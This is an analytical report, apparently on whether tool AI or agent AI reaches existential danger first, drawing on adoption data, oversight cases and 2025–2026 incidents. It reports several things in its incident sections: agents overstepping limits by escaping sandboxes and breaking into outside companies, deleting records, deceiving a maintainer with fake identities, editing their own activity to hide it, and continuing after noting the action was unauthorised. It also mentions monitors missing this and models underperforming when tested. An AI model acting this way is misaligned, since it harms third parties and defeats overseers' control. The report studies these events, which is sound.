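Even a large effect in a biology trial would not show that AI could help someone cause an existential catastrophe. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets criteria for studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using scenarios with at least 100 casualties. The world has more than eight billion people, so an AI could make an attack of that size much easier and still be of no use to someone who wanted to end humanity.

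Active Site gave its volunteers a laboratory, equipment and materials, and let them practise each task separately. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show whether anyone could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone. An attacker would have to do both without getting caught. To cause extinction, the pathogen would also have to reach isolated communities and overcome every vaccine, quarantine and other defence that people organised once they noticed the danger.

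Small advantages could add up over such a long project. If it had five independent stages, and AI made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, the whole project would be about 5.4 times (1.4^5) as likely to succeed. An unaided chance of one in a million would become about five in a million. But if nobody knows how to do one of the stages, the chance is zero however much AI helps with the other four. Hong's trial also showed no sign of such compounding. The estimated rate of completing the three main tasks with AI was 1.3 times the unaided rate, whereas three separate gains of 1.4 times would have made it 2.7 times.

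Trials with beginners mostly measure whether more people could do what experts already do. That matters for ordinary terrorism, and for Nielsen's argument if a cheap recipe for ruin exists. But as far as anyone knows, no expert has such a recipe, so turning every beginner into an expert wouldn't produce one. The risk of extinction depends more on whether AI lets the best scientists do things that no scientist can do now.

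There is much less evidence about how much AI helps experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts, and that outsiders can't replicate them. Anthropic's Mythos model scored above the 75th percentile of human participants on a test of designing biological sequences, but this measures what the model can do alone, not what an expert can do with it. A model that detects it is in a trial might also underperform, which would make the uplift look smaller.

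GovAI wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, though it expects these trials to be much harder to design and run. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. Active Site's volunteers were mostly undergraduates who worked alone for eight weeks, while a determined group could choose its most talented members, divide the work and keep trying for years. But that group wouldn't have a legal laboratory already stocked with everything it needed.

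## What companies build and what customers use

If competition favours agents, they should make up a growing share of what developers build and what customers pay for. The record since late 2024 broadly fits this, but agent use can grow for several reasons. Customers may want an AI that acts without asking them first. Developers may add agents to products that people already use, whether or not customers want them. Or the models may have become better at work that a person still approves step by step, in which case customers are paying for ability rather than autonomy. Only the first explanation directly supports Gwern's view that companies will pay to remove the human.

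### Software tools made for agents

The largest body of evidence concerns the software tools that AI systems can call. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 of these tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other programs. Developers package related tools into what the standard calls a server. A calendar server, for example, might contain one tool that reads appointments and another that adds them.

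Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. He removed duplicates, unused projects and anything a language model judged not to be a real server, which left 19,388. The same model then sorted the servers' tools into three classes. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the AI, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

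Stein estimated use from downloads in two public software libraries, which had figures for about a fifth of the servers. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

| Class of software tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
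| Action | 36% | 65% |

Downloads are a closer measure of demand than the number of published tools, which measures supply. Action tools make up a much larger share of downloads than of published tools, so the shift toward them isn't just the result of programmers publishing tools that nobody wants. Users also sometimes built tools before the big developers did. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added one to their chatbots.

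The download figures have a flaw that probably exaggerates the trend. When someone installs a server, Stein counts one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 15 tools that click and type and 5 that read, a user who installs it only to read the news adds 15 action downloads and 5 perception downloads. Programs that control a browser or a whole computer account for much of the growth, so the exaggeration could be large. The figures also leave out the connections built into chatbots, and they may show what programmers try out better than what companies run every day.

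An action tool also doesn't have to act unsupervised, since its owner can still require approval for every action. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence of demand for AI that can act, but not of demand for AI that acts without approval. Tools that only read or analyse have also kept growing. Total downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million between January 2025 and February 2026, so these tools' 35% share at the end was about 4.9 million downloads, about 60 times the total for all tools at the start.

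Software development and other computing tasks account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, although only 1.8% of the world's workers are in computing and mathematical occupations. Finance, business management and customer service account for 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads, which suggests that supply exceeds demand in those fields.

Stein reports that the number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, close to the 36-fold growth in agent tools of all kinds over the same period. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools mostly support the less risky tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. Companies may have riskier tools that they keep private.

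Another of Stein's measures gives more direct evidence of demand. The share of new servers with signs that an AI coding agent had helped write them, such as a note crediting the agent, rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Programmers chose to use these agents, and many were working on their own projects, where no employer required it. But better models also made the agents more useful, and because programming is now easier, people publish tools they wouldn't have bothered to write before. The growth in published tools therefore overstates the growth in interest.

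### Agents as products

The AI Agent Index documents finished products. Its first edition, from 2024, covered 67 systems, about three quarters of which specialised in software engineering or using a computer. The latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), covers 30 in more depth, including how much autonomy each has and how users can control it.

The new edition deliberately concentrates on the most widely used products, so the smaller number doesn't mean the market shrank. It also selects products for being highly agentic, so it can't show what proportion of AI products are agents. It is mainly evidence of supply. The index also charts a rise in new Google search terms about agents, but those searches don't show how many people buy them.

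Developers have started to combine the two kinds of product. Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 and one of its office agent, Claude Cowork, in January 2026. In September 2026 it began to merge Cowork with its ordinary chat application, so that a user can go from a simple question to a task with many steps in the same conversation. These details come from the prospectus that Anthropic filed with American regulators in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

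After a merger like this, a rise in the number of people with access to an agent mostly reflects the developer's decision. Cowork's earlier growth is better evidence of demand, because people had to choose it. According to the prospectus, Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same point after launch. But Anthropic had far more customers in early 2026 than in early 2025, so a faster start isn't surprising.

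### Revenue from agents and from chat

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Usage-based payments brought in $13.1 billion of it and subscriptions $3.2 billion, according to the prospectus figures reported in 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*.

The two figures don't show how much revenue comes from agents and how much from chat, because a company that pays by use may be running a chatbot built on Claude, and a subscriber may be using an agent. Payment by use fell slightly as a share of revenue, from 83% in 2025 to 80% in the first half of 2026, so the figures don't indicate a move towards agents.

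Claude Code's own revenue is more informative. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts its run rate, meaning current revenue converted to a yearly figure, above $2.5 billion in February 2026. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* puts Anthropic's total run rate at $14 billion at that time. This one agent therefore brought in roughly 18% of the company's revenue, and its revenue had doubled in under two months. Some of that growth was probably due to a stronger model Anthropic released in the same period, but customers were still paying for a product whose main attraction is that it does the work itself.

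The prospectus also reports that business customers spent less than $75 a month on average for each employee who didn't use Claude Code in the third quarter of 2026. For the top 5% of employees who did use it, they spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month each.

This compares the heaviest users of one product with the average user of the others, so it doesn't mean that agents are worth 20 times as much as chat. Suppose the other 95% of Claude Code users also spent $75. The average for all Claude Code users would then be 0.05 × $1,500 + 0.95 × $75, or about $146, which is only about twice $75. The filing's comparison doesn't determine the true average, which could be well above $146.

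Customers who pay by use spend more on agents partly because an agent that repeatedly reads files, edits them and runs tests uses much more computing than a chatbot that answers one question. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, which would let a customer buy about 67% more work for the same money. Still, an employer that keeps paying $1,500 a month for one programmer's agent presumably thinks the work is worth at least that.

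Chat products have far more users but earn much less from each one. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, of whom 50 million, or 5.6%, were paying consumer subscribers. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison contrasts these figures with the success of coding and general-purpose agents, which he thinks finally gave both companies a product that customers will pay a lot for. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

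Revenue probably matters more than user numbers for economic selection, because it funds the next generation of models and influences what developers train them to do. Anthropic organises its research priorities and product plans around business uses, according to its prospectus, as reported by 华尔街见闻. If businesses spend the most on agents, the company has a strong reason to make its models better at taking actions, and the same models will then power the chat application.

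Some of Anthropic's revenue has little to do with this kind of demand. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that customers who broke the company's rules provided 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some outside experts think many of these customers were querying the models in bulk to train competing ones. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue, so a few firms' decisions have a large effect on the total. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, more than in the first half of the year. However, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss.

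### Handing over whole tasks

Anthropic also samples conversations to see how people divide the work with Claude. According to its September 2025 Economic Index report, the share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task with little discussion had risen from 27% in late 2024 to 39%. Among businesses that connected their own software to Claude, 77% of use followed patterns that Anthropic classed as automation, compared with about half in the chat application. The January 2026 report showed a small shift back toward collaboration in the chat application, where people collaborated with Claude in 52% of conversations and delegated in 45%.

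This is useful evidence of how people work with Claude, but weak evidence of how often it acts as an agent. Someone who asks for a complete translation, reads it and decides whether to send it has delegated the translating, but is still using Claude as a tool AI. A long discussion in which Claude edits a company's files after every message counts as collaboration, even though Claude is acting as an agent. Businesses may also delegate more because connecting Claude to their software suits repetitive work, such as labelling thousands of customer complaints, rather than because they trust the model with more decisions.

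Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, comes closer to measuring action. Stein cites a study which found that by late 2025, requests that called software tools, including search, had risen to about 15% of all the text processed there. That is a fast rise for a new way of using models, but about 85% of the text still involved no action.

### How closely people supervise agents

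Claude Code asks its user to approve each action unless the user changes the settings. Users gradually allow it more freedom, according to a February 2026 Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let it work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with more than 750 sessions do so in over 40%, according to the website jc-aiwiki's notes on the study.

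Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. So as users gain experience, they shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. It's hard to say whether total oversight falls. Someone who interrupts at the right moment may supervise better than someone who approves everything, but an interruption only helps if the user is watching and the damage isn't already done.

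The study also can't show that experience by itself causes the change. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, and they may have trusted it more from the start. They may also give it longer tasks, which offer more chances to interrupt.

User approval isn't always an effective check on an agent. In Anthropic's session data, users approve 97% of the individual commands that Claude Code asks them about. If 3% of those commands were bad and users rejected exactly those, their supervision would be excellent. If 10% were bad, users would be missing at least seven out of every ten bad commands. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so we can't judge how well users supervise without knowing how many commands they should have rejected.

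Most stretches of unsupervised work are still short. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed in late 2025. The longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were learning to trust the agent with more. Anthropic concludes that people allow models less freedom than the models could handle.

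Part of this gap may come from comparing human working time with agent running time. Anthropic compared its figures with METR's estimate at the time that models could do tasks that take a person about five hours, but Anthropic's figures are for how long the agent runs in each turn. If the agent works six times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn does four and a half hours of human work, so the longest turns come close to METR's estimate. A typical 45-second turn does only four and a half minutes of human work, so the gap remains for typical use. Many typical tasks may be short, though, and METR's estimate is for tasks that models complete only half the time.

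Companies that build agents for their own customers or staff are cautious too. Stein cites a survey of agent developers in which 68% typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. The earlier reliability calculation helps explain why. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake 60% of the time, but fifty steps only 8% of the time. No general law requires this limit, so weak agents and the consequences of mistakes explain it better. If so, companies will probably raise the limit as agents become more reliable, and may already allow more freedom than the February 2026 figures show.

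### Mammograms

In breast cancer screening, AI has taken over part of the work, but humans still make the final decision. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, an AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

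Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI cut the number of readings by 44%, from 2,000 to about 1,120 for every 1,000 women.

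The AI therefore replaced the second radiologist on most scans, while the first one stayed. This somewhat supports Gwern's prediction, since a clinic that adopts the system saves money by using less human judgment. But the trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it doesn't show whether the remaining radiologist improves or worsens the results. The AI's weakness may be a reason to keep one, but the trial didn't test this.

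A more likely reason is the harm that errors cause. A clinic may not discover a missed cancer until a year or more later, when treatment is harder, and a false alarm leads to further tests and sometimes a biopsy. Faulty code, by contrast, often fails a test within minutes. Reading a mammogram takes a radiologist little time and missing a cancer can do serious harm, so the last human check is worth keeping even if it rarely changes the outcome. A clinic that removed its last radiologist would also have nobody else to share the blame with if a patient sued.

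The law also makes it more expensive and risky to remove the radiologist, without always forbidding it. The European Union's data protection law, which was already in force when the trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. It has exceptions, including for people who explicitly consent, and a clinic could in principle ask for that consent. The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act can't explain the trial's design, because the Act came later.

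### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, but its forecasters still decide what to publish. The news agency AFP (2026) reports in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the center ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools. On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

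People still decide where to draw a storm's path, but not because the AI is weak. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compared DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well. If the official five-day forecast was off by 200 miles, a forecast that was 30% better would be off by 140.

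The center would have predicted those storms' paths better if it had published the model's forecasts unchanged. This looks like the late period of advanced chess, when human partners started to make the team worse. But Lowry's comparison covers only a few storms from part of one season, and forecasters couldn't know beforehand which model would do best. They also have to judge flood risk and word warnings so that people act on them, and the comparison doesn't measure that work.

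The center normally issues a full forecast every six hours, so a forecaster has time to review and approve each one without delaying it. Removing the forecaster would save only a few salaries, while a bad forecast that nobody questioned could leave a city unprepared. The check is therefore worth keeping even when the AI is usually right.

Law explains less, because the federal statute that puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of forecasting the weather and issuing storm warnings doesn't require a person to draw each storm's path. Fear of lawsuits probably matters little too, because it is hard to sue the American government over a wrong forecast. The strongest reason may be political, since the public expects an official to answer for the warning and would still expect that if the model were better.

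Even a fully automated forecast would still be advice, because state and local officials decide whether to order an evacuation and families decide whether to leave. The system would become an agent AI only if someone let it close roads and send buses by itself, and the accuracy of its forecasts gives officials little reason to want that.

### Which work agents are winning

Customers are choosing agents, and the evidence is strongest in software. Programmers download tools that take actions, let coding agents help write most of their new servers for the Model Context Protocol, and pay far more for heavy use of an agent than for ordinary chat. As programmers gain experience, they give the agents more freedom. Code suits agents unusually well because a programmer can test it immediately, restore the previous version after a mistake, and keep the agent away from the system that customers use.

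Selection for agents is much weaker outside software. Use of office agents is growing quickly from a small base, and developers are building them into chat products before knowing how much autonomy users want. Fried reports that half of the 500 largest American companies pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but that its products made up less than 0.1% of these customers' total expenses in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in yearly expenses would spend less than $10 million a year on them, which is enough to automate some tasks but not to run the business.

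In medicine and public warnings, organisations have mostly bought better tools. They use AI to reduce the number of people who check a result, as with the second radiologist, but keep someone who can reject it. The hurricane case shows that this arrangement can last even after AI becomes a better forecaster than the human. It would probably be less stable in work where a person's approval takes up much of the total time and a competitor that skipped approval could quickly undo any mistakes.

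## Incidents and the order in which danger thresholds were reached

No AI system has caused an existential catastrophe, but there have been smaller disasters and near misses, and developers have announced when they thought their models were becoming dangerous. The dates of these incidents and announcements give some evidence about whether tools or agents become dangerous first.

### Harm that people intended

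On 1 January 2025, a soldier shot himself in a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the truck exploded, injuring seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information that was already public and had warned him against illegal activity. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program.

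Both men used AI as a tool, but people bombed buildings long before chatbots existed, and these two might have managed without one.

A tool can also contribute to a death that nobody planned. In August 2025, two parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility.

By the summer of 2025, criminals were using AI agents. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and had then demanded ransoms. In November, it reported a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign.

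Even these attackers kept a human involved in the most important decisions. They had a practical reason to, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Like the bombers, the attackers chose the goal themselves, but if the AI had only given advice, they would also have had to carry out most of the steps. A catastrophe caused this way would be misuse of an agent, and it would fit the claim that agents pose existential risk first even if the agent did exactly what its user wanted.

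### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026, agents broke into real systems without anyone asking them to. The most serious case began at OpenAI in May, while the company was training research models it didn't plan to release. The models worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and many had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May one agent left a note in a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file. The service became an unofficial message board, and on 26 May an agent used it to reach the internet.

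The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. Rebuilding it erased the message board. OpenAI also restarted a set of difficult cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI.

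None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer the test required, but wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. They rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

The break-in is more worrying evidence of instrumental convergence than the hide-and-seek experiment, because the agents were collecting real passwords and servers. Some stopped their own tasks and looked for access that might be useful to the group. But OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded similar behaviour, such as searching for hidden files. The agents may have learned a habit without working out that access is useful for almost any goal.

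Thorstad suggested that an agent's other aims could hold it back, but recognising a limit didn't reliably stop OpenAI's agents. One noted that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, but continued in order to get the solution. Another paused over a similar concern, and a third agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and a fourth in September. In all four, the instructions for a cybersecurity test told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected:

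- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real.
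- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents disclosed in July as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. After further study, it concluded that Claude had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. When Anthropic re-ran the internal research model from several points in the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

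Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight in any of these four cases. That makes them much less alarming than an agent trying to take power. Still, the deletion of the records shows that an agent can do damage just by being wrong about what it is allowed to attack. A person who read the plan beforehand might have noticed that the company was real.

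### The UK AI Security Institute incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks so it could measure the models' full ability. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents didn't have to escape from anything to reach the internet.

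Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

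In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was also suspicious opened it safely in an isolated environment.

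AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm, but the institute says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The agent could write and submit the code by itself, but it needed approval from a person, who was paying attention, to get the code into the project.

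The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also broke the limits in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it to deceive people or forbidden it to, and AISI had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told not to.

### Replaying the attack

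*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. When an agent's record of its work becomes too long, its software replaces it with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue while another program simulated the results of its actions, so that nothing reached the internet.

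With as many as 16 of these edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

They also asked the model directly about the maintainer. After about four edits, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. So the same model, with the same information, could give the right warning when asked a question but act against it when it had a task to finish. This case, based on a real attack, shows the same gap between judgment and action that appeared in laboratory experiments.

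The result only partly supports the idea that an adviser is safer than an agent. With fewer edits, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though a human programmer might well have written those. The gap in some other models also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Finally, the researchers asked the model whether an attack would be harmful, whereas an engineer using it as a tool might have asked it to recommend a plan.

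A second experiment used 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how often models would attack somebody outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

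Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. GPT-5.5's result was zero, but it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm in its reasoning for stopping, which makes the result less reassuring.

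In Anthropic's own simulation of its Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved badly about 30% of the time. The two newer models' rates were much higher than in AISI's results, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on the scenario.

These results also suggest that danger may not always rise with ability. In an earlier analysis of cybersecurity tests, AISI found no clear trend in cheating as models became more capable, and concluded that training had a large influence. A more capable agent may be less likely to attack, although it can do more damage if it does.

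### Monitoring and the European Commission's response

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who thinks people have grouped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic's had a connection by accident, and AISI's had one on purpose. In all three cases, in Martin's view, nobody was monitoring the agents.

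If so, some of the danger is fairly easy to reduce. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour and can block it. But its separate monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they also treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true.

The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The Commission's power to enforce the rules began on 2 August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

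The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. The Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts have questioned whether the law allows this. If it doesn't, the rules would cover an agent that a company sells but might not cover a more capable one that it keeps for research, such as the model mainly responsible in OpenAI's case.

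### When developers raised their safeguards

AI developers set thresholds in advance for model abilities that would require stronger protection. The first thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI acted on concerned people who might use AI to make weapons.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. These included filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and better security against theft of the model. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic applied the protections because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, although it hadn't established that it did.

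OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer, on 17 July 2025. The company treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. It judged that the system had not reached the High level for AI self-improvement.

The system that triggered OpenAI's biological safeguards was an agent. Opus 4 was less clear-cut, because people could use it as a chatbot or through Claude Code, which became generally available on the same day. The danger each company described was mainly that of a tool, since a person would use the AI's help to make a weapon. But an agent can find papers and combine their findings without further instructions, so its ability to act may have made it a better adviser.

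In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming agent, as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. This threshold is harder to assign to either tool AI or agent AI, because a person could direct such a model at a target, or the model could choose one itself, as happened in July.

The threshold for AI-accelerated research came later. On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speedup. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR also thought that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the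 acceleration.

Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models or on any particular agent.

AI can also speed up research without running it on its own. In the TasteVal experiment, a model that only proposed experiments did about as well as one that also carried them out. A company could in principle cross this threshold with very good tools, though Anthropic's researchers use agents heavily.

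### What the order suggests

| Date | What went wrong | What developers declared |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A bomber uses a chatbot's answers | |
| May 2025 | A second bomber does the same | Anthropic adds safeguards against weapons misuse |
| July 2025 | | OpenAI adds biological safeguards, for an agent |
| September 2025 | Spies direct an agent against about thirty organisations | |
| January 2026 | An agent breaks into real systems during a test | |
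| February 2026 | | OpenAI adds cybersecurity safeguards, for an agent |
| July 2026 | Agents break into Hugging Face, and Mythos 5 attacks an open-source project | |
| November 2026 | | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research |

In both columns, people using AI's answers come before agents acting against their instructions. Anthropic made its two declarations almost 18 months apart. This somewhat supports the view that tools used by people become dangerous before agents do.

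The order of these incidents is weak support for the view that tool AI poses existential risk first, partly because chatbots had a head start. Millions of people were using them before agents could do much, so someone was likely to misuse a chatbot's answer before an agent broke into a company. The gap was also short, with only about a year between the first bombing and the first known break-in by an agent that nobody had directed at a real target.

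The thresholds are even harder to compare, because they are warnings that developers set at different distances from the danger. In the earlier example, agents become catastrophic at an ability of 60 and tools at 80. If there is no lag between the two, and a company sets its warning at 45 for tools and 55 for agents, the tool warning comes first, but agents still cause the first catastrophe. A company that worries more about biology may set its biology warning lower.

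Evidence suggests that the biological warnings came early. In the Active Site trial, which used models from mid-2025, AI help made no detectable difference to whether beginners completed the main laboratory tasks. Anthropic's research threshold was also precautionary, since it rested on expected progress. The dates therefore show when each company became worried enough to act, which isn't the same as when its models became dangerous.

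Companies also define the thresholds differently. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if it helps the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. Anthropic's threshold concerns how much AI speeds up progress overall. So two companies with equally good models could announce that they had reached a threshold at different times, or one might never announce it.

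The record of incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI has gaps. Anthropic missed the January break-in when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only in August. It then searched roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious. At OpenAI, one team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know what it meant. On 16 July, Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in that OpenAI connected to its own agents four days later.

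Misuse of tools may be harder still to count. Developers can search their own transcripts but not those of people who run downloaded models at home, and police may never learn that an attacker consulted a chatbot. A longer list of agent incidents in 2026 could therefore partly reflect how hard the companies looked for them.

The rates aren't comparable either. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of AISI's 122 runs, while only a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users have used it to plan violence. But AISI had asked its agents to hack something and had removed the filters that might have stopped them, whereas most ChatGPT users ask for nothing dangerous.

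The incidents also fell far short of an existential catastrophe. The bombers injured 11 people, and the agents stole data and deleted records. To threaten humanity, an attacker with a chatbot would need far more knowledge and laboratory skill, and an agent would need to keep operating while people tried to stop it. OpenAI's agents kept going for weeks and recovered after the company erased their message board, which is closer to this persistence than anything in the earlier record. But OpenAI wasn't yet trying to shut them down. Once it understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked the main model away.

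## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 were too small and too close together to settle which kind of AI will endanger humanity first. Other evidence comes from the opinions of people who study AI and the predictions Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern made years ago.

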